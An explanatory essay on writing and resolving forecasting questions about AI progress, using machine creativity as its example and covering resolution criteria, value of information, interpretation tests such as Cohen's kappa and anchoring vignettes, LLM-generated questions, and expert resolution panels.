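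A question is underspecified if its criteria don't cover something that might well happen. Suppose a question about speech recognition resolves as yes when a reputable journal article finds that commercial software makes fewer errors than people. According to the guide, an article might find the software better in some fields and worse in most others. A question on whether a study will find that experts prefer AI fiction to human fiction would have the same problem with Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, in which the experts' preference reversed after the models were fine-tuned.

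A question resolves spuriously when an event meets the wording of its criteria but not their purpose. The guide adapts an example from the Good Judgment Project, a question on whether an incident in the contested South China Sea would cause loss of life by 2018. If a battleship had accidentally run over a fishing boat, the answer would have been yes. If the US government nationalised Ford to keep its car factories open, it would technically have nationalised an AI lab, because Ford does research on self-driving cars. A question about whether a song "made with AI" will top the charts could resolve as yes because an engineer used AI to remove the hiss from an old recording.

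The guide uses "trivial pathways" for cases where the outcome depends mostly on something the question writer wasn't interested in. For example, to predict when AI will become superhuman at the video game Angry Birds, a forecaster would do best to estimate whether anyone with enough money and skill will bother to work on it, rather than how hard the game is for a computer. Few people were interested in the yearly competition, and performance had even declined. Similarly, the date when a major opera house first stages an AI-composed opera depends heavily on its directors' taste and how many years ahead they plan.

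A badly chosen threshold can also make forecasts of little use. Whether the world will spend less than $100 trillion on AI research in a single year is too obvious to be worth forecasting. A less obvious example is the date when machines could do 100% of jobs. It might be much later than the date for 99.999%, only because a few unusual jobs are surprisingly hard to automate.

For films, the threshold appears to matter a great deal. *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality movie ...?* replaces the big-budget standard with that of *The Room*, a famously bad film. Traders gave it 68%, compared with 26% for a high-quality film. Both thresholds leave the outcome uncertain enough to forecast, but the 68% figure is older, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the threshold's effect.

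The last failing is an incentive to misreport beliefs. Someone asked whether the world will end in 2024 does best to give the lowest probability the site allows, whatever they believe, because they can collect a reward only if the world survives. A similar problem arises if a magazine can't tell whether AI has become creative, and so rewards the forecasters whose answers are closest to the group's median. A forecaster who thinks the probability is 80% but expects the median to be 30% does best to answer 30%.

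The same project released a free database of 76 questions about AI progress. The project team said that most earlier public questions about AI had these failings, as did many of their own, and they called operationalisation an unsolved problem. They often improved a question's resolution criteria after forecasters had worked with it. They also rated each question's robustness, meaning how well it avoided the six failings.

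One question that they rated highly was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. It looks fragile, since the answer might be no only because no lab had tried. The authors therefore allowed three routes to a yes:

- a credible report of such a score on a set of problems that the AI company DeepMind had published in 2019
- a ruling by a council of experts that such a model was 95% likely to be possible if a competent lab tried
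- a result on another test that the council was 95% confident was equally impressive.

The council's ruling on what a lab could do resembles AI Impacts' idea of feasibility, but it replaces the vague "could" with a 95% threshold and assigns someone to apply it. The authors had no good remedy for the tendency of the best benchmark score to exaggerate progress. The top-scoring model may have learned the benchmark's quirks rather than the underlying skill.

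They also quoted a standard from Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance. If E is the important event and Y is a yes on the question, a good question has

P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1

An opera house that refuses to stage work by machines makes P(Y | E) too low. In the battleship example, P(not Y | not E) can be too low because an accident can cause the question to resolve as yes without the kind of conflict the writer had in mind.

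### One question in four drafts

> Draft 1: Will AI be creative by 2030?

This draft fails the clairvoyance test, and on some meanings of "creative" the answer is already yes.

> Draft 2: Before 1 January 2031, will an AI write a novel that is both original and good?

The second draft uses the standard definition of creativity, names a product and sets the deadline. But it excludes music, science and every other kind of creative work, as well as the view that creativity depends on the process. It also doesn't specify who decides whether a novel is good, or how much an editor may do.

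> Draft 3: Before 1 January 2031, will the Booker Prize shortlist include a novel whose publisher states that software wrote the entire text?

If a literary prize settles the question, anyone can look up the answer, and experienced judges decide what is good. But the outcome also depends on things the question writer can't control. The organisers might bar machines, publishers might not submit a novel written with AI, or an author might conceal how much the software wrote. The judges would also know where the novel came from, which could count for or against it. If the answer is no, we may learn very little about what AI can write.

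> Draft 4: In a blind test in 2030, will novels by one AI system beat novels by published novelists in at least 8 of 20 pairs for originality, and in at least 8 of 20 for quality?

The resolution criteria for this draft settle the remaining choices.

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| System | The organiser names one system on 1 January 2030, before anyone sees the briefs. It may be fine-tuned or unreleased. |
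| Human help | The system receives the same 200-word brief as the novelist. Nobody chooses between versions or edits the text. |
| Product | A novel in English of 60,000 to 100,000 words for each of 20 briefs |
| Opponents | 20 people who have each published at least two novels, with eight months to write |
| Judges | Five editors or critics for each pair, who don't know which novel is whose and vote separately on originality and quality |
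| Reliability | All 20 briefs count, and an unfinished AI novel loses. |
| Cost | The computing for each AI novel may cost no more than the novelist's fee. |
| Feasibility or adoption | Feasibility only: nobody has to publish or buy the novels. |
| Evidence | The organiser publishes every vote and deposits the novels in a library. |
| Closing date | The end of 31 December 2030, Coordinated Universal Time |
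| Missing evidence | The question is void if the organiser has not published the votes by the closing date. |

The threshold of 8 wins allows for bad luck. If the AI's novels were exactly as good as the novelists', it would have a 50% chance of winning each pair. It would then win fewer than 10 of the 20 pairs about 41% of the time, but fewer than 8 only about 13% of the time. The lower threshold also makes it easier for weaker systems to pass. A system with a 30% chance of winning each pair would still reach 8 wins about 23% of the time.

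Unlike the third draft, the fourth depends on what AI can write. It is more expensive, since somebody has to pay 20 novelists and find readers for 40 novels. It also ignores any better system that the organiser didn't choose, and a novel that broke the rules of fiction might lose because its readers weren't ready for it. The question is void if there is no test, so forecasters don't have to predict whether anyone will fund one, but they may wait until 2031 and never receive a score.

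### What precise questions miss

Someone who wondered whether AI will be creative may feel that a contest between 40 novels doesn't answer their question. *Hurdles of using forecasting* raises this objection to AI forecasting in general. Misha Yagudin, who contributed to the piece, knew of at least five ways to operationalise "human-level AGI". According to the piece, question writers have two options, and neither is great. They can leave such a term loose and accept that forecasters will be talking about slightly different things, or they can put a lot of effort into making it precise.

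Precision can also make a question miss the most important change. Portable music players gave people a different way to listen without automating concert halls. Software might likewise change fiction by writing interactive stories for each reader, without producing a novel that could win the contest in the fourth draft. *AI safety forecasting questions* addresses this problem by including close substitutes in its definition of automated labour. When a restaurant replaces waiters with a counter and screens, the work counts as automated even though the customer's experience is different. A question writer could allow substitutes for novels too, but somebody would have to decide how similar they must be.

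Sarma and colleagues suggest that precise criteria make forecast dates for AGI too early. Prediction platforms need verifiable criteria, so they ask about something narrower and easier to reach than AGI in the broad sense. This is plausible when a few tests replace a wide range of abilities. But extra conditions can make a target harder to reach. An AI might write one excellent novel with an editor's help years before it could pass the fourth draft's test, which requires 20 unedited novels.

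One reply to the objection is to use several questions for one concept. *Hurdles of using forecasting* recommends combining overlapping questions into a summary index, as is done in *Future Indices*, a report by the US think tank CSET. An index of machine creativity might combine the novel contest with a question about whether artists have adopted a style that a machine invented. It might also include a question from the Open Philanthropy list about when at least 15% of new US patents will be for designs generated mainly by AI.

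Such an index somewhat resembles the meaningless 47% from the panel whose members each used their own definition of "creative". But here every forecaster answers the same set of questions, so readers can see the separate answers, and the index can't rise just because people come to prefer a different definition.

The writer still has to choose the weights, and someone who gives the patents 80% of the weight has largely decided that creativity means invention. Several questions also take more work to write and resolve than one, and forecasters can find a bundle of similar questions dull. Some concepts stay ambiguous anyway, and the piece gives "disempowering humanity" as an example.

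### Choosing between questions by their value

A writer with dozens of precise questions and only enough money for a few needs a way to compare them. McCaslin and colleagues used value of information (VOI), which measures how much someone expects the answer to one question to change their view of another. Let U be the event that people ultimately care about, and let *c* be a yes on the question that a forecaster might answer first. Then

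VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c), P(U))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability *q* is from an old one, *p*:

KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information (VOI) is zero if the forecaster's view doesn't change. McCaslin and colleagues expressed VOI as a percentage of its maximum, which is the value of learning whether U itself will happen.

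Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that software will write most of the novels sold in 2060. She thinks the AI has an even chance of passing the contest in the fourth draft. If it passed, she would raise her 20% to 30%, and if it failed, she would lower it to 10%. The contest would have 6.5% of the maximum VOI. She also gives a 1% chance that a novel by AI will win the Nobel Prize in Literature by 2031, and a win would raise her 20% to 90%. The Nobel question has only 2.3% of the maximum VOI because a win, though it would change her forecast much more, is so unlikely.

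In the study, U was human extinction caused by AI before 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Interviewees had to name events that they considered at least 10% likely. The researchers then drafted several versions of each question and compared how much of the original idea each version kept, how it might produce a false yes or no, how practical it would be to resolve and how much mental effort it would take to forecast. They also adjusted thresholds that made an answer too close to certain.

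Superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the resulting 75 questions, and the researchers used these quick answers to help choose a shorter list. Eight superforecasters then gave slower judgements on 13 of the new questions and ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones' advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.025). The new questions with later dates were on average 11 times as informative as the popular ones, but that result was not significant (p = 0.10).

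Two of the popular questions were about creative or literary work. The one about an AI-made film scored 0.00% of the maximum, rounded, and the one about reading a novel scored 0.05%. The score depends entirely on U, so either could still be a good question about creativity. If U were the future of the film industry, Alexander's film question might score very well.

A single forecaster can also raise a question's average score. The most informative question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of voting, banking or other parts of ordinary life. Its average score was 3.55% of the maximum, mostly because of one superforecaster who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person's score was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%.

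The quick screening may also have removed some good questions. For questions resolving by 2030, the correlation between the superforecasters' one-minute judgements and their later ones was only 0.03. The method is laborious, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that future projects write only one or two questions per interview.

People also disagree about which questions are informative. McCaslin and colleagues surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, each of whom rated some of the questions. The experts' top choice was whether, in 2070, the world would still have no AGI that was both highly capable and, on several tests, aligned (reliably doing what its developers intend). It scored 14.7% of the maximum among the experts but 0.4% among the superforecasters. With so few people, the gap could be due to chance. If it is real, a writer who chooses questions by how informative they are also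 has to choose whose uncertainty to reduce.

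## Testing whether people read the question the same way

Rereading a question doesn't show its writer how other people will interpret it, and they can interpret even plain words differently. Schober et al. (2018), in *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, studied survey interviews about tobacco use. After each interview, the researchers gave respondents standard definitions and asked the questions again. In 131 interviews, 12% of respondents changed their answer about whether they had ever smoked 100 cigarettes.

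"Creative" is much more abstract than "smoking". Smith, a survey researcher at the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago, found that people understood "confidence", another abstract word, in four ways: as trust, as capability, as attention to the common good, and as following the respondent's own interests. Some differences in interpretation don't matter, since some of the smokers had an unusual idea of a term but would have given the same answer anyway. The question writer needs to find the differences that would change a forecast or a ruling before the forecasting exercise opens.

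### Cognitive interviews

In a cognitive interview, someone reads the draft question, answers it, and explains what they took it to mean. For a question about an AI writing a novel, the interviewer might ask what would have to happen for the answer to be yes, or whether the AI still "wrote" the novel if an editor cut a third of the text. Asking "Did you understand the question?" is much less useful, because people who misread a question usually think they understood it.

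The interviewer's follow-up questions can also distort the answers. Conrad, Davis and colleagues warn in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (2025) that these questions can make people more inclined to agree. Asking "What did you take 'AI' to mean?" is therefore safer than asking "Did you take 'AI' to mean a single model?"

A few interviews can reveal a misreading but can't show how common it is. To find that out, the writer can ask a larger group the same open question and count the answers. In *Everyday Concepts and Classification Errors* (2006), Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues asked 60 people what makes a place someone's usual residence. The two most common answers, sleeping there and keeping belongings there, each came from only half of them. A writer could similarly ask people what makes a novel creative.

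Explaining a term to people who misunderstand it can make their answers more accurate, but it doesn't always work. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) compared strictly standardised interviews, in which interviewers leave the interpretation to the respondent, with conversational ones, in which they say whatever is needed to get the intended meaning across. Tourangeau and colleagues cite earlier work by the same two researchers in which such explanations made answers much more accurate. However, *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* reports that some attempts to clarify a term failed and some seemed to make understanding worse. In a forecasting tournament, any clarification should go into the published wording, because an organiser who explains a term privately to one forecaster has given that person a different question from everyone else's.

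### Case sorting and Cohen's kappa

Two people can repeat the same definition and still apply it differently. In a case-sorting test, readers receive the criteria and short descriptions of real and invented cases, then label whether each case meets the criteria.

Tourangeau and colleagues used this method to study two kinds of error. Readers may apply their own definition instead of the one they were given, or apply the right definition and still be unsure about a borderline case. The researchers wrote two definitions of "residence" and two of "disability", one close to everyday use and one more technical. People given the technical definition of residence seemed able to keep it separate from the everyday meaning, but with disability, people seemed to fall back on the everyday meaning. People also classified clear examples more accurately than borderline ones.

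"Creative" is probably more like "disability", since people have firm ideas about it before they read any definition. The set should therefore include cases where the everyday meaning conflicts with the written one. If the criteria concern only the finished work, one case could be a brilliant novel by software that feels nothing. A reader who rejects the novel because the software feels nothing is using Jefferson's meaning. The set also needs plenty of borderline cases, because the criteria are most likely to fail there.

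Suppose two readers sort 40 cases by whether each would count as a yes to the question "Before 1 January 2031, will an AI write a novel that is both original and good?" Each accepts 20 cases, and they give the same answer on 30 of the 40.

| | Reader B accepts | Reader B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A accepts | 15 | 5 |
| Reader A rejects | 5 | 15 |

They agree on 75% of the cases, but two people who each accepted half of them at random would agree on about 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

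pₑ = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

A kappa of 0 means that the readers agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. These two readers have a kappa of 0.5, which isn't good enough for a scored question because people would dispute a quarter of the cases at the deadline.

The correction matters most when nearly all the cases are easy. If each reader accepted 36 of the 40 and they agreed on 34, the raw agreement would rise to 85%. But chance would produce 82%, so kappa would be only about 0.17. Kappa also depends on which cases the writer includes, and it is imprecise with only 40 cases. The 95% interval around a kappa of 0.5 runs from roughly 0.23 to 0.77.

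The ten disputed cases are more useful to the writer than the score. Each reader accepted five that the other rejected, so neither is stricter overall, and they seem to be applying different rules. Perhaps Reader A accepted five novels that an editor had heavily rewritten, while Reader B accepted five that the software wrote alone in close imitation of a living author. The criteria would then need a limit on editing and a rule about imitation.

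The writer should revise the criteria when readers disagree about a case that could plausibly happen before the deadline and would change the outcome. If one reader overlooked a sentence, moving or shortening it may be enough. If both readers can cite the criteria to support their answers, the criteria have a gap or a contradiction. The writer can leave far-fetched cases to whoever rules on doubtful outcomes, because a rule for every case would make the question too long to read. The US census has residence rules for 31 ambiguous situations, but its short form in 2000 mentioned only 11.

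Two readers can also agree and both be wrong, for instance if they ignore the definition and use the everyday meaning. The writer should therefore label the cases first and compare the readers' labels with those labels as well as with each other. After revising the question, the writer needs new readers, because the old ones have learned what it is supposed to mean.

### Split samples

A case sort shows how people apply the criteria, but not whether a change of wording affects their forecasts. To test that, the organiser can randomly split a trial group and give each half a different wording of the question. The halves should be similar in every other way, so if their forecasts differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be the cause. This method revealed the gap between HLMI and FAOL forecasts.

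Small trials can detect only large effects. Suppose forecasts within each half have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 40 people in each half, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 19 points between the two averages at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 10-point difference as reliably would take about 140 people in each half. A writer with only 20 volunteers would learn more from interviews and a case sort.

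If two versions of a question produce similar forecasts, the difference between them may not matter, or people may not have noticed it. Suppose half the forecasters see a version that allows an editor to change 10% of a novel, and the other half see a version that allows no changes. If both halves give the same probability, the organiser can ask them which of a few edited novels would count. If both halves choose the same novels, they probably missed the rule about editing.

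In their second experiment, Tourangeau and colleagues also tested whether an unfamiliar name, such as "enumeration unit" for a residence, would make people pay more attention to a definition. More people consulted the definition when the name was unfamiliar, but there was strong evidence that they still relied on the everyday meaning, especially for disability. Replacing "creative" with an invented term might therefore help a little. "High-level machine intelligence" is already an unfamiliar term, but the survey answers suggest that some people still relied on a general impression of advanced AI.

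### Anchoring vignettes

Some exercises ask for a rating, such as how creative the best AI system will be in 2035 on a scale from 0 to 10. A strict judge may give a 4 to a system that a generous judge would give a 7. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) presents a way to correct for this. Each person rates the thing in question and several short descriptions, called anchoring vignettes, on the same scale. Because everyone rates the same descriptions, differences in those ratings show how differently people use the scale.

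King and colleagues asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. Respondents also rated how much say five people without clean drinking water had, based on short vignettes. For example, Alison supports an opposition candidate who is about to win, while Moses can't vote and thinks nobody in government cares. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party from power. The order reversed once the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the vignettes. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's.

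King and colleagues also give a simplified formula, which assumes that there is no random error in the ratings. If y is someone's rating of the thing in question, and z₁ and z₂ are their ratings of a low and a high vignette, the adjusted rating is

(y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

Here is how it might work for two panellists who rate AI systems.

| | Panellist 1 | Panellist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette: a system that imitates existing authors competently (z₁) | 4 | 1 |
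| Vignette: a system that invents a style other writers adopt (z₂) | 9 | 6 |
| The best system in 2035 (y) | 6 | 4 |
| Adjusted rating | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Panellist 1 gives the future system the higher number, but Panellist 2 expects it to come closer to inventing a style.

The method relies on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes and for the thing they are asked to rate. Someone who judges machines more harshly than people would break this assumption if the vignettes described human writers, so the vignettes should describe machines.

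The second assumption, vignette equivalence, is harder to meet. Apart from random error, everyone has to see the same level of the quality in each vignette, on the same single scale. Suppose one panellist judges creativity by output and another by what the maker feels. A description of a system's novels gives the second panellist almost nothing to rate, and no adjustment will put their ratings on one scale. King and colleagues accept that no procedure can produce comparable answers when a variable means completely different things to different groups. Vignettes can therefore correct for differences in strictness only among people who share a meaning of "creative", so the organiser has to get panellists to agree on a meaning first.

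### Settling the definition in a Delphi panel

A Delphi panel can use its first round to test whether members read the question the same way. Each member writes down what they would count as creative and sorts the same set of cases, without seeing anyone else's answers. The organisers circulate the results, members comment, and the organisers settle the wording before the panel makes its first forecast. This also makes it harder for members to choose a definition that protects a forecast they have already defended.

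*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports a Delphi study with an open first round of this kind, although the study's purpose was to set research priorities. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part. One of the four opening questions was whether forecasting AI progress is, or could be, a well-defined research topic. Four facilitators merged equivalent answers, linked common themes and sent the experts a summary for comment. In the second round, 12 of the experts rated the resulting questions and methods for importance and feasibility.

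The facilitators had to use their own judgement to decide which answers were equivalent, group the questions into clusters, and order the clusters by how much they thought each one interested the participants. This is a sensible way to shorten a long list, but in a round about definitions, a facilitator who treated "surprising" as another word for "original" could remove one view of creativity before anyone had discussed it.

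Organisers could steer the panel even more by circulating their own definition first, since members might correct its details without questioning its general approach. If all 90 people in the hypothetical panel adopted the organisers' definition and answered like those who already held it, the forecast would be 2%, 40% or 100%, depending only on which definition the organisers chose.

To reduce this risk, the organisers can collect panel members' definitions before showing their own, and circulate the original answers alongside any summary. They should also publish the definitions the panel rejected and how many people preferred each. If the panel remains divided, it can make a separate forecast for each definition.

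### Questions written and checked by language models

Language models can now write forecasting questions and check their wording. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company. AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions with resolution criteria from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents then rated each question on whether it was worth forecasting, whether its wording was unambiguous, and whether another agent could resolve it. The system kept only questions with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499, or about 11% of the drafts.

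A human forecaster checked a random sample of 100 of these questions after their deadlines and found that three had to be annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. But the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the sample is too small to show that the system writes better questions than people do. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and another 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting. The system also resolved the questions itself, and 4 of the 100 resolutions checked were wrong.

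Good Judgment, the forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project, has a much lower opinion of questions written by AI. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, Adler (2025) describes how he and a colleague gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok a detailed prompt for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. Gemini's questions assumed that exact casualty figures were available. Claude set a 50% threshold for sanctions without explaining how to measure them, and Grok often wrote questions that nobody could resolve until long after the fighting ended. In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* repeated the criticism and added that no benchmark tests how well a model chooses and frames questions.

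These findings are compatible because Good Judgment looked at what chatbots wrote in response to a prompt, while FutureSearch measured the questions that survived several rounds of checking. Bosse and colleagues had seen similar faults in early experiments, when models without web research wrote invalid questions and invented sources for resolving them. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* explains the design on the grounds that checking a question's quality is much easier than writing a good question from scratch. Adler gives no error rate, so his examples show what can go wrong but not how often. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, and both used models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

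FutureSearch's results are weak evidence that such a system could handle a word like "creative". Its questions were mostly about topics like regulation, markets, diplomacy and court cases, where an official body often settles what counts. One asked whether the US Food and Drug Administration would approve a particular eye drug by the end of 2025. People who disagree about whether the drug deserves approval can still agree on whether the agency approved it. All three annulled questions were annulled because data was unavailable, not because people disagreed about a word. The questions also had deadlines within about three months, which leaves little time for a word's meaning to change.

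The filter may also have kept the error rate low by removing contested terms. An agent that rejects ambiguous questions should reject "Will AI be creative by 2035?" but might accept a question about a literary prize. None of the three checks tests construct validity, so the system could replace a contested term with a convenient proxy without anyone noticing.

Agreement between models also can't replace a test on people. FutureSearch used three agents based on the same model to resolve its 1,499 questions, and they disagreed on 131. The two agents with identical prompts disagreed with each other less often than either did with the third, whose prompt was different. Copies of one model may all misread a question in a way the forecasters would not, or miss a misreading that is common among people. A question writer could still ask a model to invent borderline cases, such as a novel assembled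 from a thousand machine-written drafts, and have some of the intended forecasters judge whether each one counts.

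## Settling the outcome when judgement is needed

Forecasters who agree about every borderline case in a test may still face one in 2035 that nobody imagined, and then somebody has to rule on it. A question writer can avoid most such rulings by counting something, but some terms, such as "important", lose their meaning when reduced to a count. Defining an important proof as one that gets 500 citations within five years could include a flawed proof, because mathematicians also cite papers to correct them, and exclude one that finishes off a subject, because it leaves little to add. Changing the number wouldn't fix this. Mathematicians judge importance by asking what a result explains and what it makes possible, and nobody can list all the good answers in advance.

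A resolution panel is a group of people named in advance to judge whether the event in a question has occurred. With a panel, the writer can keep a word like "important" and let people who know the field decide whether it applies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). One LEAP question is whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. If the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, reports a solution that people found with AI's help, five specialists will vote on the AI's contribution. A majority must agree that it was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

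That statement contains three conditions, so the result can depend on how the specialists vote. Suppose they disagree as follows.

| Mathematician | Original? | Important? | Unlikely without the AI? | Accepts the whole statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Votes in favour | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

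If the panel votes on the whole statement, as FRI's wording implies, the AI's help doesn't count as substantial, but if it votes on each condition separately, all three pass by four votes to one. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. It could easily affect judgements of creativity, because the standard definition has two parts. One majority might judge a novel to be original and a different majority might judge it to be effective, without a majority judging it to be both.

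### An early council of judges

In 2019, a group called Parallel Forecast announced the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, an attempt to supply judges to any forecasting project that needed them. Researchers with technical knowledge of AI would volunteer to answer the questions that projects sent. The council could have ruled on whether a competent lab could build a model to pass the high-school mathematics exam.

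The council's founders wanted to give credit to forecasts that were right about the technology but would be marked wrong under the question's literal wording. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could teach itself to play Othello better than any person. The methods behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, would very plausibly have been good enough, but nobody had bothered to use them to build a powerful Othello player. The council could rule on whether, with more than 95% confidence, someone with the technology of 2020 and a stated budget would have succeeded. It could also compare results on two benchmarks if researchers had abandoned the one in the question, or decide what counted as "hard-coded domain knowledge".

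The founders also hoped to ask for plain opinions, such as how plausible a research programme looked three years later. They recognised that forecasters might then study the judges rather than the subject, so they wanted judges whose opinions would be harder to predict than the event. Such judges are hard to find for questions about creativity. If three of the five judges are known to share Jefferson's view that a machine has to feel what it writes, a forecaster can safely answer no without knowing anything about AI.

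The council launched as a trial and doesn't seem to have become a lasting service. Later projects have appointed their own judges, though FRI mostly uses them only as a fallback. For a question about scores on a mathematics benchmark, it will use the developer's published figures and consult at least three outside experts only if those figures are unavailable. *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines the relative economic value of AI models by what a "theoretical" panel of experts would conclude from benchmarks and other evidence. Forecasters therefore know what they are estimating, but nobody can score their answers unless somebody convenes the panel.

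### Who sits on a panel and how it votes

The choice of judges partly determines what the question means. In the Finnish interviews, only computer scientists required creative work to be useful, so a panel of them might reject a strange poem that a panel of artists would accept. The question writer should choose people who can apply the question's definition of "creative", and exclude anyone who has bet on the outcome or works for the developer. If the deadline is ten years away, naming positions is safer than naming people, for example the five most recent chairs of a literary prize jury who are willing to serve.

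Every judge should receive the same file of evidence. For a question about creative ability, the file needs to include failed attempts as well as successes. It shouldn't include current forecasts, since a judge who knows that the market stands at 95% may hesitate to rule against it.

Hiding the author from the judges prevents prejudice against machines, but it doesn't suit a question about how the work was made. The judges can vote blind, then vote again after being told how the work was made. The organiser publishes both votes, and the question states which one counts. The blind vote won't work for a machine-written novel that has been in the news, because the judges will recognise it.

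Judges should vote privately before any discussion, or the most confident judge may decide the result. If each of five judges has a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be right about 84% of the time. The gain is smaller when judges tend to make the same mistake, which is likely if they trained at the same places or have just listened to the same colleague. Discussion can still correct factual errors, so the organiser could allow it after the private vote and let judges change their votes if they give a reason.

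An odd number of judges can still tie if one of them falls ill or abstains. Four judges who were each equally likely to vote yes or no would tie 37.5% of the time. The question writer can appoint a reserve judge, count a tie as no or declare the question void. Counting a tie as no is simplest, and it is fair as long as forecasters know the rule before they answer.

Even when a result is a number, people can disagree about who is entitled to judge it. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers. Suppose a market had asked whether an AI would "win gold" that year. A literal-minded judge could have answered no because only human contestants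 receive medals. Another might have accepted Google DeepMind's result but not OpenAI's, and a third might have accepted both. Neither system solved the sixth and last problem, so neither result would have justified a yes if the market had asked whether an AI would solve all six.

### Expert ratings without a definition

In creativity research, panels often work without any written definition. Amabile introduced the best-known method, the Consensual Assessment Technique, in 1982. The researcher asks a group of people to make the same kind of thing, such as a collage or a short poem, and recruits judges who know the field. Each judge rates all the works for creativity, alone and in a different random order, using their own idea of what the word means. They compare the works with each other rather than against an outside standard. They also rate qualities such as technical skill and how much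 they like each piece, so the researcher can check whether the creativity ratings differ from these other ratings. If the judges largely agree, the researcher uses their average creativity rating as the measure.

When a researcher asks judges to decide what is creative without giving them a definition, selecting the judges is similar to defining the term before forecasting. A forecast of what five poets will call creative in 2035 is therefore partly a forecast of how poets will use the word.

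The technique also doesn't produce a yes-or-no answer by itself. Judges may give a high rating to the best of ten bad poems. To use the technique in a forecasting question, the question's writer has to include human work among the pieces being judged and set a threshold, such as the machine's poems receiving a higher average rating than those of published poets.

Individual judges often disagree about creative work, but averaging their ratings removes some of the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much. If the ratings of any two judges have a correlation of *r*, the average rating from *k* judges has a reliability of

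R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability here is roughly the correlation to expect between this panel's averages and those of another panel of the same size from the same pool of judges. If single judges correlate at 0.3, five judges give

R = (5 × 0.3) / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 1.5 / 2.2 ≈ 0.68

and ten give 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. It would take 21 judges to reach 0.9, so each extra judge adds less than the one before. The formula needs ratings of many works. An organiser whose panel will rule on one novel can't calculate a correlation from that novel, but could have the judges rate a practice set first.

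As with Cohen's kappa, a high reliability figure doesn't show that the judges are measuring creativity. If they all mistake polished prose for original prose, their ratings will correlate well, and adding more judges who make the same mistake will raise the figure further. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, expert and lay judges reached opposite verdicts on the quality of prompted models' writing, and agreement within either group could not have shown which group was right.

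### What a wrong ruling does to a forecast

Forecasters have to allow for the chance that a panel gets it wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the event happens, *s* the chance that the panel recognises it if it does, and *f* the chance that the panel says yes when it hasn't happened. Then

P(YES) = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance that an AI will invent a new literary style by 2030. She expects the panel to recognise a real case 90% of the time, and to be taken in by a false one 5% of the time. The probability of a yes is

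0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067

She should answer 6.7% to get the best expected score, even though that is more than three times the probability she gives the event itself. About 73% of that figure comes from the chance that the panel says yes by mistake, so if the panel does say yes, the probability that an AI has really invented a style is only 0.018 / 0.067, or about 27%.

The effect is much smaller for events that are about as likely as not. With the same panel, a forecaster who believes an event is 50% likely would forecast 47.5%. Panel error therefore matters most for unlikely events, including many of the dramatic ones that people most want to forecast. It resembles spurious resolution, except that the error comes from judges misapplying the wording, which may itself be perfect.

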